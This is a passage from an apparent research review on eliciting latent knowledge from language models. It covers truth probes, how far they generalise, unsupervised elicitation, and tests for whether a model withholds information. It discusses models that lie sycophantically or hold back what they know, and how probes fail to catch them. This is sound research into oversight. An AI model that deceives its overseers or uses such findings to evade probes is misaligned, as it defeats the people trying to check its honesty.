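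A newer method, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), gives a language model the quality of oversight for each training example, then prompts it in use to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center considered a similar scheme in 2022 and objected that the model may learn how the training labels depend on the stated quality of oversight. Because no ideal evaluator produced any of those labels, the model would then have to guess how to answer for one.

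These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but they give little evidence of how often it would. Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at about 50%. Experiments could help determine whether real networks favour the translator.

### How far probes for truth generalise

A probe trained to tell true statements from false ones is the closest thing to a reporter in current research. There is good evidence that a language model's activations contain this information. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work on "quirky" models, in which probes recovered correct answers from the activations even when the models' outputs were wrong. The harder question is whether a probe trained on statements whose truth people know remains accurate on other statements.

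Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In a model with 32 layers, the probes were almost perfect on these statements from the fourth layer on. But between the fourth and tenth layers, they misclassified nearly all negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." A probe that checked only whether the city and the country belong together would make the same errors, and it would do as well as a probe for truth on the original statements. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well, but transfer was much worse when judging a statement required counting or several steps of arithmetic.

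*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the diamond problem by separating truth from what a user believes or expects. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random honest statement above a random dishonest one, so guessing scores 0.5. In a 70-billion-parameter model, probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and events in fiction. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model had dropped its original answer to a science question because a supposed expert preferred another.

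A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them. So a general signal exists, but finding it took labelled examples of the lies that the other probes missed. Steering the model along the general direction slightly worsened its answers, so the model may not use that signal to produce them. Training a model as a chat assistant seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect with probes trained on other kinds of truth, which scored 0.74 on these lies in the original model and 0.62 in the chat version.

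In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the consistency and ensemble ideas. One method, which needs no labels, looks for a direction along which "Is this claim true? Yes" and "Is this claim true? No" get opposite, confident scores. Truth has this property, but so do other features. On a collection of political claims, most methods picked up the claim's political leaning, even though the prompt asked about truth. Combining several probes avoided this mistake but failed on a similar test with toxic comments. Probes trained on easy questions had trouble too, and many methods gave equally confident scores on contested political opinions and school maths. No method did reliably well on all the tests.

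Better labels can help a probe work on new questions. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained the probe to recognise whether the added word was right. The label then can't be predicted from an answer's length or style alone. In one small model, this lowered the score on familiar questions from 0.77 to 0.76, but raised it on two new collections from 0.65 to 0.74 and from 0.54 to 0.65. Across three models, it helped in five of six transfers to new collections.

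The scheme doesn't remove these shortcuts completely, though Bhandari and colleagues present it as doing so. Suppose 70% of short answers are correct and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe that accepts "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones is right 70% of the time without any information about truth. That rule is harder to learn than one based on length alone, which may be why the probes transferred better.

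Even perfect transfer between subjects can be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for lies transferred between geography, science and history without error, but each subject had only 12 facts, and the probe may have recognised how the lies were worded.

Developers can also ask a model how likely something is. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's underlying belief from many of its responses. For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of that estimate's predictive performance, and for weak models much less. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a test for whether a model is withholding information. If its actions track the truth better than its stated probabilities do, it must have information that those probabilities leave out. The test requires a record of what was true, so a developer could run it on thousands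 of ordinary predictions but not on a theft that nobody can detect.
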